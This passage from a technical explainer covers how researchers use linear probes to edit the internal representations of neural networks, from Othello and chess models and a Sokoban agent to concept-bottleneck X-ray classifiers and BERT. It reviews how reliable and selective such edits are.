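|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, by gradient steps | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Do the same on unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour, by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc in the second half of the game, by adding a vector | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Mark a disc as not captured on the latest move, by subtracting a vector | 1.69 | 0.49 |

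In the second half of a game, the network often found the legal moves before the layer where probes could first read the whole board correctly. This suggests it had another way to find moves, perhaps from simpler patterns. Surprisingly, editing its representation of the board still changed its predictions to match almost perfectly, so it must also have been using that representation.

The simpler method became possible once the researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. If the network stores ownership and the turn separately, a disc's colour depends on a combination of the two that no weighted sum can detect, as in the earlier example of a car that is nearby whenever two numbers have the same sign.

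The choice of labels can therefore decide whether a simple edit is possible, and the labels that seem natural to a person may be the wrong ones. The right choice can also vary between networks. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trained linear probes on chess models using fixed colours, and they were about as accurate as earlier probes that used "mine" and "yours". Chess pieces never change colour, which may make fixed colours easier to track. A developer would do well to try several ways of labelling the same property before giving up on linear probes.

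More recently, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) tested edits that change several squares at once, using ordinary linear probes and a structured probe. The ordinary probes use 192 separate directions, three for each square. The structured probe learns one vector for each square and one for each possible content, and combines them by multiplication. It needs only 58% as many weights. Both kinds of probe produced edits with almost no errors on 1,000 test boards. This is stronger evidence than the grid game provided that people could combine corrections, because here all the facts shared a single list of 512 numbers.

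### Removing a piece from a chess model's board

Othello-GPT's training on random games may have made it unusually easy to edit. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results with a version trained on human games. Later research described in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) may help explain this. The version trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. If a network doesn't have one consistent representation of a position, an edit that works after one sequence of moves may fail after another.

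Karvonen suspected that the human-game version was trained on too few games, about 130,000. To test whether more games would help, Karvonen trained two language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human chess games written as ordinary game records. More than 99% of the models' moves were legal. Linear probes read the contents of each square with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 75% on untrained networks.

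In each of the editing test's 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square. The game record still implied that the piece was there. The edited model then produced five moves, and Karvonen checked whether they would be legal with the piece gone.

| Model | Legal with the piece removed, no edit | Legal with the piece removed, after the edit | Legal on the real board, after the edit |
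|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

This measure is less strict than the one for Othello. The unedited models scored so badly mainly because they kept moving the missing piece, so an edit that only discouraged them from moving it would also have raised the score. The last column is better evidence that the edit emptied the square. At least 6.6% of the larger model's moves were legal only with the piece gone, since 92.0% were legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the real one. For example, a queen could move to the square where the missing pawn had stood.

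*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders for editing chess models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a hidden representation into many component features without using labels. Edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits based on the autoencoder's features. Linear probes need labelled examples, but collecting them appears to be worth the effort when the aim is to change one particular fact.

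Another of Karvonen's edits made the models play better. Probes could classify a game's players as weak or strong, a distinction the models presumably learned because it helped predict the next move. Karvonen had the 16-layer model play Stockfish, a chess program, at its lowest level, starting from boards with 20 random moves already played. The model scored 16.7%, with a draw counting as half a win. Adding a "high skill" vector from a probe raised the score to 42.2%, and adding one from the difference between average representations raised it to 43.2%.

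The random moves probably looked like beginners' play, and the model continued the game in the same style. A skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skilled. From the normal starting position, the better vector raised the score only from 69.6% to 72.3%. So the edit was closer to an instruction to play well than to a fact about the position. It brought out ability that the model wasn't using but didn't teach it any chess.

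### Why an edit may need repeating

Li and colleagues had to repeat their edits to Othello-GPT at several layers, because the representations of earlier moves still described the real game and the next layer could undo a single edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons why one edit wasn't enough. Each layer adds its results to a running total, so information from earlier layers may survive alongside the edit. The network may also compensate for disturbances of any kind, as researchers have observed in other language models.

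In the grammar experiment, the LSTM's correction lasted after a single edit. An LSTM's hidden state and cell state are its only record of the words it has read, so it can't reread the subject. A driving network that looks back over several seconds of video would be more like Othello-GPT. If the passenger's edit changes only the representation of the latest frame, the earlier frames will still show a road with no car on it.

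The edit doesn't always have to be repeated across layers, even in a network of the same type. Karvonen edited the 8-layer chess model at one layer at a time and measured how often its moves were legal with the piece removed.

| Edited layer | Legal moves | Difference from no edit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
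| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

The rate was 41.0% with no edit and 90.4% with edits at several layers. A single edit at the fifth layer did nearly as well. As in Othello-GPT, very early and very late edits did badly, and an edit at either of the first two layers was worse than no edit. Karvonen notes that a single edit has to be stronger and depends heavily on choosing the right layer, so editing several layers is safer.

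### Choosing the strength without knowing the answer

Many of the best results depend on a choice that someone using the method couldn't make. For each test board, Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths per edited square, in every combination. Picking the best combination requires knowing which moves should be legal, so their near-zero error counts show what an ideally tuned edit can do.

When Karvonen used one edit strength for every position, the best legal-move rate was 92%. Searching for a strength that worked for each move separately raised the rate to about 98%, so most of the failures came from edits of the wrong size.

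One remedy is to calculate the strength from the probe, using the formula for the smallest edit that brings a linear probe's logit to a chosen target. Karvonen tried this with a target of −10. It worked, but was consistently one or two percentage points worse than a single fixed strength. The formula gives the same probe logit in every position, but the size of the change needed to affect the later layers may vary between positions.

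The length of the input may be a better guide to edit strength. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits to a chess model should weaken exponentially as the game record gets longer, to keep the model's output valid. Software can apply such a rule without knowing the right answer, since it only has to count the moves so far.

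### Why false facts have been easier to write than true ones

The game-playing networks responded correctly to over 90% of the best edits, while the grammar edit removed between a sixth and a third of the LSTM's errors. This is partly because the grammar edit was a single small step, whereas researchers often edited several layers of the game-playing networks and tuned the strength of the edits.

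Another difference is that the Othello and chess networks had nearly always represented the position correctly before the edit. When the researchers changed one square, everything else the network needed was in place. A network that has made a mistake may have several things wrong with it, or may have gone wrong in a later layer that the edit doesn't repair. A high success rate at writing in false facts shows that the network uses the property and that the edit can change it, but it probably overstates how many real mistakes the same edit would fix.

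Othello-GPT could provide a direct comparison. Cao and colleagues found that its probability of making an illegal move rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at the 58th move. Probes also become less accurate at reading the board towards the end. A researcher could find late positions in which a probe misreads one square, write in that square's true contents, and count how many illegal predictions disappear. Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, and Karvonen instead started from the real board and wrote in a different one.

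These networks are also tiny by current standards. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights and the larger chess model has 50 million. Each performs a single task with fixed rules, so researchers can label every square perfectly and check every output. If they wrote a fact such as "the pedestrian is about to cross" into a network, it would be less clear which outputs were correct.

### Redirecting an agent's plan

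Sokoban is closer to the passenger's problem because the network has to act over many steps. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2025, researchers used linear probes to read and change the plans of a trained Sokoban agent.

The agent's network has three layers, and each keeps 32 numbers for every square of the maze, so the researchers could probe and edit one square at a time. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

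To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers tried to make it take the longer of two routes. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the "never" vector to squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

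They also made the same edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The simulated driving experiment lacked this kind of control.

| Edited layer | Agent walks the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe | Box goes the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

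The trained probes did far better, so the direction of the edit mattered. But the untrained ones succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the walking routes, the standard deviation across five untrained probes was 33 to 38 percentage points, which was about as large as the average or larger. Some meaningless edits must have diverted the agent quite reliably, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can deter the agent from taking it. Without this control, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the agent had responded to the information in an edit when it had only been disturbed.

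The researchers used another set of 200 levels to test whether edits could help. In each level, a box stands at the entrance to a corridor, next to a target. The agent's usual first move is to push the box onto the target, which blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. It solved none of these levels without intervention, but it solved most of them when the researchers made it wait before moving, which gave the network more time to compute.

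The researchers got a similar effect without the wait by writing in a missing part of the plan, that the agent would later step into the corridor entrance. With a suitable layer and strength, the agent often moved the box out of the way and then solved the level. At the second layer, this edit about the agent was highly successful, while writing in where the box should go worked no better than using an untrained probe. At the third layer, the edit about the box was more successful. The paper gives these success rates only in plots.

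This resembles what the passenger is trying to do. The network was about to make a serious mistake, the researchers supplied something it had missed, and it used that to work out the next move. However, they wrote in part of a plan, which is closer to a command than a fact about the maze is. They also had to know enough about the solution to choose the right part.

The same approach failed in an experiment with two agents. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small grid with three corridors, where each agent has to reach its own goal without colliding with the other. Neither is told where the other is going. A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted the partner's corridor more accurately as the agent watched its partner move. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.34 at the start, about the same as guessing, and 0.90 by the fifth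 step.

Writing a different corridor into the agent's memory slightly changed its next action but not its longer-term behaviour. Only edits for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random vector, and their effect was just 1.35 times as large. The blog's author thinks the policy reads this information from different directions than the probe does. The timing of the edit may also have mattered, because the agent could still see its partner and so could have corrected the false information on the next step, much as Othello-GPT could undo a single edit to its board. The Sokoban researchers repeated their edits as the agent moved.

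## Can a network be trained to respond better to such edits?

Researchers can train a network to respond better to edits instead of looking for edits that suit it. Laguna and colleagues tried both approaches on image classifiers. Writing findings from radiologists' reports into an ordinary chest X-ray network did not improve its answers until they retrained the layers that follow the edit.

### Why not build the network around concepts?

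If a developer knows in advance that doctors will want to correct a network, the obvious choice is a concept bottleneck model. ("Concept" is this field's word for a property that people have a name for.) If g is the part that predicts the concepts and f is the part that predicts the answer from them, the model calculates

ĉ = g(x), y = f(ĉ)

Developers often train both parts together, minimising the error in the answer plus some multiple of the error in the concepts. Suppose the model gives "fluid in the lungs" a probability of 0.1, but a doctor can see fluid. The software replaces 0.1 with 1 and runs f again. Because f has no other input, it can't use another copy of the information, as the later layers of an ordinary network can.

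But labelling the whole training set takes a lot of work, and a hospital may already have a network that works well without a bottleneck. Rebuilding a large network can also require too much computation. Laguna and colleagues used layers from the image generator Stable Diffusion to classify everyday photographs, but did not have enough computing power to retrain it as a bottleneck model.

They therefore left the network's design alone and edited z with a linear probe, using their penalty on the distance between z and z'.

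### Measuring whether edits help

To compare networks, Laguna and colleagues defined intervenability as the average loss before the edit minus the average loss after it:

intervenability = E[L(M₊(z), y) − L(M₊(z'), y)]

Here y is the correct answer, L measures the error in the network's prediction, and E is the average over images and the concept values a user might supply. A positive number means edits help.

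For example, suppose two X-rays both show a disease. An edit raises the network's probability of disease from 40% to 70% on the first and lowers it from 80% to 75% on the second. With the usual loss, −ln p, the first edit reduces the loss by 0.56 and the second increases it by 0.06. The intervenability over these two images is about 0.25, even though the second edit made the prediction worse.

A low score doesn't always indicate a fault in the network. If the representation already contains the correct value of every concept, inserting the true values adds nothing. If the concepts are irrelevant to the network's answer, its answer shouldn't depend on them. The score also depends on how the software makes the edit. When Laguna and colleagues measured the distance between z and z' by angle instead of straight-line distance, edits slightly worsened an untuned network's classification of animals.

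### Training the later layers to use the edit

Laguna and colleagues then trained networks to make better use of edits, a procedure they call fine-tuning for intervenability. It keeps M₋ and the probe fixed and adjusts only the weights of M₊, to minimise

E[L(M₊(z'), y)]

For each batch of labelled images, the software computes z and the probe's predictions, then replaces a random half of the predictions with the true values. It finds the z' that fits this mixture, runs M₊ on it, and adjusts M₊ to bring its answer closer to the correct one. In most experiments, the researchers made 150 passes through the labelled set.

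Training did not simply maximise intervenability, because this could make the network's ordinary predictions worse. The gap between the two losses grows when the loss after the edit falls, but also when the loss before it rises. Keeping M₋ fixed avoids having to retrain the probe repeatedly, since any change to M₋ would also change z.

A simple case shows why tuning should work. Suppose M₊ is a single weighted sum, u·z, followed by the logistic function. One training step adds a small multiple of (y − p)z' to u, where p is the predicted probability. With a linear probe for one property, z' is z + kw, where k is positive if the edit writes the property in and negative if it takes it out. The step therefore includes a multiple of k(y − p)w. Both k and y − p are positive when the property is present and the answer is yes, and both are negative when the property is absent and the answer is no,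 so their product is positive in either case and this term moves u towards w.

In an earlier example, the probe's direction w was (2, 1) and the later layers' weights u were (1, −2), so edits along w had no effect on the output. If tuning adds 0.1w to u, the weights become (1.2, −1.9) and u·w rises from 0 to 0.5, so edits along w now change the output. Tuning makes the network use the probe's direction, whereas dropout probes and causal probes are meant to find directions that the network already uses.

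### Which networks responded?

Laguna and colleagues tested edits on seven datasets and reported the results mostly in plots. Tuning also made edits more effective on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs that the table leaves out.

| Data | Concepts | Edits to the untuned network | Edits after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, concepts determine the answer | 30 | Helped, but less than in a bottleneck model | Helped about as much as in a bottleneck model |
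| Synthetic, answer also depends on 90 hidden concepts | 30 | Helped | Helped more, and the network stayed ahead of the bottleneck model |
| Photographs of 50 animal species | 85 | Helped | Helped more, and the network overtook the bottleneck model |
| Photographs of 200 bird species | 112 | Helped | Helped considerably more |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | Helped | Helped more |
| Chest X-rays from two hospitals | 13 | Did not help | Helped, and the network overtook the bottleneck model |

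In these tests, a program inserted the concept values from each dataset's labels. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the language model GPT-3 wrote the list of concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, determined which ones applied to each image. This avoids paying people to label the images, but the values treated as correct are then another model's estimates.

In the animal and bird tests, the network also receives more information than a user would normally provide. Their labels describe the species, so every grizzly bear has the same 85 values, and anyone who supplied all of them would have identified the animal.

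### Chest X-rays

The X-ray networks classified images by whether they showed any finding. The 13 concepts included pneumonia, fractures, fluid in the lungs and support devices. In the larger collection, from a hospital in Boston, the researchers used 54,276 images, one per patient. They set aside a tenth of these, about 5,400, to train the probe and tune the network. A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers left out images with uncertain labels.

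The table gives the results for the Boston X-rays before any edits. AUROC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with a finding than to one without, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The Brier score measures the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers, so lower is better.

| Network | AUROC | Brier score |
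|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.789 | 0.444 |
| Tuned for edits | 0.808 | 0.314 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.765 | 0.427 |
| Bottleneck added to the trained network | 0.801 | 0.301 |
| Tuned with concepts as extra inputs | 0.773 | 0.459 |
| Tuned to predict the concepts as well | 0.785 | 0.450 |

Tuning the network for edits made it slightly better even without edits. The gain of 0.019 is about three times the typical variation between training runs. Extra data alone doesn't explain the gain, because the networks in the last two rows used the same 5,400 extra images and did no better than the untuned network. The images could still have contributed part of the gain, since the original network had not trained on them.

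The Brier score improved much more. The untuned network was overconfident, as neural networks often are. When predicted frequencies were plotted against actual ones, the tuned network's probabilities were much closer to the actual frequencies. This matters to a doctor deciding how seriously to take a prediction of 80%. But the Brier score for animals barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.195.

It is less clear why edits failed on the untuned X-ray networks. Laguna and colleagues suggest that these networks may not have relied strongly on the 13 findings. The probe's much lower accuracy than on animals (an average AUROC of 0.74 instead of 0.99) can't fully explain the failure, because edits helped untuned networks on the first kind of synthetic data and on CIFAR-10, where the probe scored only 0.72 and 0.71.

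The researchers used linear probes for the X-rays. Probes with a hidden layer made edits more effective on the synthetic data and the animals, but the paper doesn't report testing them, or dropout probes, on X-rays. The reversal on question answering showed that a different probe can make a failed edit succeed, so a developer who wants to avoid retraining should try other probes before tuning.

The question also made the X-ray test easier than it sounds, because a doctor who has confirmed pneumonia already knows that the X-ray shows a finding. A harder and more useful test would have the network predict something the doctor couldn't deduce from the concepts, such as how the patient will respond to treatment.

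### How many labels does tuning need?

Laguna and colleagues varied the size of the labelled set on the first kind of synthetic data. They normally used 10,000 examples, but edits still had a clear effect with only 50. The benefit shrank moderately as the set got smaller, and bottleneck models trained on equally small sets did worse.

A hospital could easily label 50 X-rays, but this result probably doesn't carry over to them. Each synthetic concept was present in half of the examples, whereas many medical findings are rare, so 50 X-rays might include only one or two fractures, or none. The paper doesn't report how the X-ray results change with fewer labels.

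### Why adding the concepts as inputs did worse

A simpler way to inform a trained network is to append the concept values to z and retrain the later layers on the longer list, which requires no probe or edit. Laguna and colleagues did this with M₋ fixed, using 0.5 for any value the user hadn't supplied. During training, they replaced each true value with 0.5 half the time so that the network would learn to handle missing values.

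On the synthetic data, this worked less well than tuning for edits, and giving the network concept values helped less than editing an untuned network did. On the X-rays, it also lowered the network's unaided AUROC from 0.789 to 0.773.

The training may explain the second result. In a network with 13 extra inputs, all of them are missing in only about one training example in 8,000 (0.5¹³), but in use they are all missing whenever no doctor has supplied any values. The later layers therefore learn to depend on true values that are usually absent in practice. Tuning for edits avoids this mismatch because it uses the probe's own predictions in place of the missing values. Laguna and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the extra inputs did no harm on the animal photographs, where the task was much easier.

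### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A bottleneck model can't use anything that its list of concepts leaves out. If two species of bird match on every listed feature, f receives the same values for both and has to guess, however clearly the photograph shows the difference. In the language of information theory, the concepts C are complete only if the image X says nothing more about the answer Y once C is known:

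I(Y; X | C) = 0

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy by cutting the list of concepts for 50 animal species from 85 to 9. An ordinary network classified 92.5% of the photographs correctly, while two strict bottleneck models managed about 68%. A linear classifier given the true values of all nine concepts still reached only 76%. So even if a person corrected every mistaken concept in such a bottleneck, it could still be less accurate than the ordinary network without help.

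The X-ray bottleneck may have suffered from a different problem. Its 13 concepts should almost determine whether there is any finding, but the model has to predict them from the image, and it does so poorly. An ordinary network may be able to detect that an X-ray is abnormal without identifying the specific abnormality, whereas a bottleneck model has to rely on its predictions of the 13 concepts.

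Marcou and colleagues brought their models' accuracy back to about 92% on the shortened animal list by adding a residual path for other information. But a large residual can let the network make predictions without using the concepts. When they used a residual of 500 numbers in a similar test on birds, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy.

Their remedy, which resembles tuning for edits, was to add a term to the training loss for the error that remains after someone has corrected every concept. This encourages the network to use the corrected values. With the added term, corrections greatly improved accuracy even when there were 500 residual numbers.

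*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) introduces the term and argues that accurate models need to carry information beyond their concepts. On a list of 22 bird concepts, a strict bottleneck was right 47.6% of the time without corrections. A model with a large residual, trained with this term, was right 73.3% of the time and still improved when someone corrected its concepts.

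The same training also worked on a network with no bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 numbers in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary network, one for each concept, and overwrote them with the true values during part of the training. The loss had no term for predicting the concepts, but the network still learned to respond to corrections, and the chosen numbers came to predict the concepts with an average AUROC of about 0.81. Training can therefore create a place to write a fact instead of relying on a probe to find one. Unlike the method of Laguna and colleagues, this method has to be applied while the whole network trains, and it requires concept labels for the training images.

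### Training for partial corrections

A doctor will rarely check every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that benefits when every concept is corrected also benefits when only some are. They define harm as the average loss after a correction minus the loss before it, which is intervenability with the sign reversed.

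One study trained models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Training on the fully corrected case worked as intended once all 50 values were right. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss at some point exceeded its value before any correction. The final layers had learned to combine the concepts with the residual, and a partly corrected list could produce combinations that were absent from training.

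Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every case in which correcting one more concept raised the loss. This cut the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and the average worst rise in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%. Even the rise of 0.0054 was about a quarter of the harm that full correction did to models without either kind of training. These are averages over many images, so the harm to a particular image could be much greater.

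Laguna and colleagues always corrected a random half of the concepts during tuning, so their networks trained on partial corrections, but only in that proportion. A doctor who supplies one finding out of 13 gives the network much less information than it had in training.

### What tuning gives up

Tuning means retraining the network, which the edits were meant to avoid. It changes the weights of M₊, so the developer has to test the network again before anyone uses it. It also changes the network's predictions without any edits. These improved on X-rays, but on the bird photographs the tuned network was visibly worse than the original. Because tuning uses only true values, it may also make the network rely on whatever a user writes in, even when it is false.

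Training the network this way keeps much of the original method's appeal. M₋, the hidden representation and the probe stay the same, so other software that uses the representation still works. The large training set needs no concept labels. Tuning layers from an existing network such as Stable Diffusion took between 10 minutes and an hour, while training an X-ray or animal classifier from scratch took up to 10 hours. After this training, a doctor can supply a new fact about each patient without retraining the network.

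Because M₋ doesn't change, a developer could also keep both versions of M₊, using the tuned version when a doctor supplies a finding and the original otherwise. This would preserve the original network's tested behaviour in ordinary cases, but those predictions wouldn't get the tuned version's improvement in calibration.

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a similar option into bottleneck models. They froze a trained model and added a small module that estimates how its concepts vary together. If a user corrects concept i, the module also shifts the score of each related concept j:

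new score of j = old score of j + (Σⱼᵢ/Σᵢᵢ) × (change in score of i)

Here Σⱼᵢ is the estimated covariance between the two scores, and Σᵢᵢ is the variance of the score for i. Correcting the colour of a bird's breast can therefore also correct the colour of its underparts. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this would be useful if a regulator had already approved the model.

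On the one dataset tested, of birds, the module raised average accuracy over the course of the corrections from 95.5% to 96.8% and took about 12 minutes to train. Most of the benefit came from linking the concepts, since including corrections in the module's training raised the average only to 97.0%. That training took nearly four hours, about twice as long as training the original model.

When a network keeps making the same mistake, it makes more sense to repair the network than to correct each case. Xiong, Dong and colleagues automated such repairs in *Intervening in Black Box*. They trained a simple concept model to imitate a network on classes it often confused, removed the concepts that contributed most to the errors, and trained the network to match the corrected model. Accuracy rose by up to 2.64 percentage points, and by about one point on average. In a comparison on three datasets,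 removing random concepts produced about two-fifths of the gain, so some of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the choice of concepts. The repair doesn't use information from a user about a particular image, so it can't help a doctor who has noticed something unusual in one patient's X-ray.

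## Does the edit change only what it was meant to change?

A doctor who writes pneumonia into an X-ray network wants the network to keep everything else it has detected in the image. But the edit may change other properties, especially ones that often occur with pneumonia. It may also turn z into a list of numbers unlike any the later layers received in training, which makes their response hard to predict.

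### How one edit can write in two facts

In the earlier worked example, the probe for nearby cars had weights w = (2, 1), and adding d = (1, 0.5) to z raised its logit by 2.5. Suppose another probe, with weights v = (1, 1), detects wet roads. The same edit raises the wet-road logit by v·d = 1.5. If that probe gave a 50% chance of a wet road before the edit, it gives 82% afterwards, and the car may slow down on a dry road. The smallest edit leaves the wet-road logit unchanged only if v and w are perpendicular.

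The probe's training examples can make this worse. If most of the images with nearby cars show city streets, the probe can do well partly by detecting city streets. An edit along the probe's weights will then write in some information about city streets along with the car.

Liu measured this kind of overlap in the medical study described earlier. About 88% of the signal that marked a failure in the model's reasoning was shared with the computation the model needed for the task. Because of this overlap, erasing the signal lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

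### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues call an edit complete if it fully changes the intended property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They measure both with "validation probes", which they train separately from the probe that guides the edit, on different examples. In those examples, the intended property and the other property vary independently, so a validation probe can't predict one from the other.

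completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_target)

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before)/m

Each P lists the probabilities that a validation probe assigns to a property's possible values. Completeness uses the probe for the intended property, and in P_target the desired value has probability 100%. Selectivity uses the probe for some other property. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists, and m is the largest distance any edit could produce, so both scores run from 0 to 1.

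Suppose that after an edit, the validation probe for cars gives "car nearby" a probability of 95%, so completeness is 0.95. The probability of a wet road has also risen, from 20% to 50%. The distance is 0.3 and the largest possible distance was 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is about 0.75 here. It is low whenever either score is low, so an edit that does nothing gets a low reliability score even though it is perfectly selective.

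### Which edits were most reliable?

Canby and colleagues tested edits on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences with the verb blanked out, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edit was meant to change the subject, "boy", from singular to plural. They measured selectivity by whether the edit also changed the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys".

They compared three gradient-based methods with a linear one. The gradient-based methods, which other researchers had designed to produce adversarial examples, use a probe with a hidden layer and change each number by at most ε. The linear method, AlterRep, trains a series of linear probes, each on what remains after removing the directions of the earlier ones. It then moves z to the other side of their boundaries. The table gives each method's scores in BERT's last layer, at the strength that made it most reliable.

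| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (gradient) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack (gradient) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD (gradient) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Two methods that erase the subject's grammatical number instead of changing it scored only 0.46 and 0.43. One of them uses the same linear probes as AlterRep, so the difference in their scores comes from how they use the probes. Unlike a changed number, an erased one doesn't correspond to any real sentence.

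In the first nine of BERT's 12 layers, however, the gradient-based methods were more reliable. FGSM and PGD at the fourth layer had the best combination of completeness and selectivity in the study. The researchers suggest that BERT may store the subject's number in a less linear form in these earlier layers. A developer therefore can't assume that the best method at one layer will be the best at another.

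These results probably understate how selective ordinary gradient descent can be. FGSM moves every number in the representation by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the loss, even if the number barely affects the probe's output. Tucker and colleagues' method changes such numbers very little. The comparison also varied both the editing method and the type of probe, because the gradient-based methods used non-linear probes and AlterRep used linear ones.

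### Does reliability predict the effect on behaviour?

Before any edit, BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one 98.6% of the time. Using AlterRep to reverse the subject's grammatical number in the last layer cut that rate by nearly 100 percentage points at most edit strengths. Random damage would have left BERT right about half the time, so the edit must have made it systematically favor the opposite form.

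More reliable edits generally had larger effects, mostly because they were more complete. The gradient-based methods changed the verb most often at strengths above their most reliable setting, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much worse. A large change in a network's output therefore doesn't show that the edit left everything else unchanged. The researchers tested behaviour only with edits to the last layer, so the relationship between reliability and effect could be weaker for earlier layers.

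Selectivity also covers only the properties measured. A score of 0.72 for one noun's grammatical number doesn't show whether the edit changed the sentence's tense or topic. And since the validation probes were trained only on ordinary representations, they may be inaccurate on edited ones that are unlike any of these.

### Representations the network never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common ways of changing hidden representations, including adding the difference between two averages (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*). All three produced representations that differed measurably from the ones the networks normally compute.

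Some of these differences are harmless because the later layers ignore them. Others activate a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive, which the researchers call a hidden pathway. They illustrate this with a tiny network in which four numbers feed three units. The network assigns an input to class A if any unit is active, and otherwise to class B. Ordinary inputs in class A activate either the first unit or the second, and no ordinary input activates the third.

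Adding the average difference between the classes changes the network's answer from B to A for both of the example's B representations. In one case this activates the first unit, as a real member of A would. In the other it activates only the third, so the network reaches the intended answer in a way that never happens without an edit.

An edit that works through a hidden pathway is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know how the network normally works. It can also matter to a passenger who only needs the car to get the right command, because the edit may stop working when the situation changes. Grant and colleagues added a context-dependent number to their example. For some values of that number, the edited input was classified as a third class, C, although no unedited input would have been. Similarly, an edit might make a car brake correctly in every test on a dry road but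 swerve in the rain, and nobody can test every possible context.

Beiming Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models to find out which edits would use them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally. Methods that optimise an edit used the pathways in models of every size. Liu also developed a test that keeps later units within their range in ordinary runs with the same output and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. The test worked less well when every unit in the hidden pathway stayed within its usual range.

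### Does a smaller edit do less damage?

One way to limit unwanted changes is to keep z' close to z. The method of Laguna and colleagues penalizes the distance between them, and Tucker and colleagues stop the edit once the probe's loss is low enough. But with linear probes, halving an edit halves both its unwanted effect on the wet-road logit and the effect the passenger wanted on the "car nearby" logit.

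The experiments by Canby and colleagues support this objection. Their gradient-based edits already limited how far each number in the representation could move, and the researchers tried many limits. Even with the best limit, 0.112, selectivity was only 0.37 to 0.40. Tightening the limit improved selectivity but reduced completeness.

Keeping the edit small can make it less selective. In the example with w = (2, 1) and v = (1, 1), the smallest edit that raises the car logit by 2.5 is (1, 0.5), and it also raises the wet-road logit by 1.5. The edit (2.5, −2.5) raises the car logit by the same amount without changing the wet-road logit. But it is more than three times as long, so a distance penalty would favour the edit with the side effect. The extra length is much smaller when the two probes' directions are nearly perpendicular.

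Staying close to the original z also doesn't guarantee a normal representation. Suppose roads without cars produce representations near (0, 0), roads with cars produce representations near (4, 4), and the probe's boundary runs halfway between. An edit that starts at (0, 0) and stops just past the boundary ends near (2, 2), which is unlike the representation of any real road. A longer edit would end near (4, 4), among the representations of roads with cars. This may partly explain why stronger edits sometimes work better.

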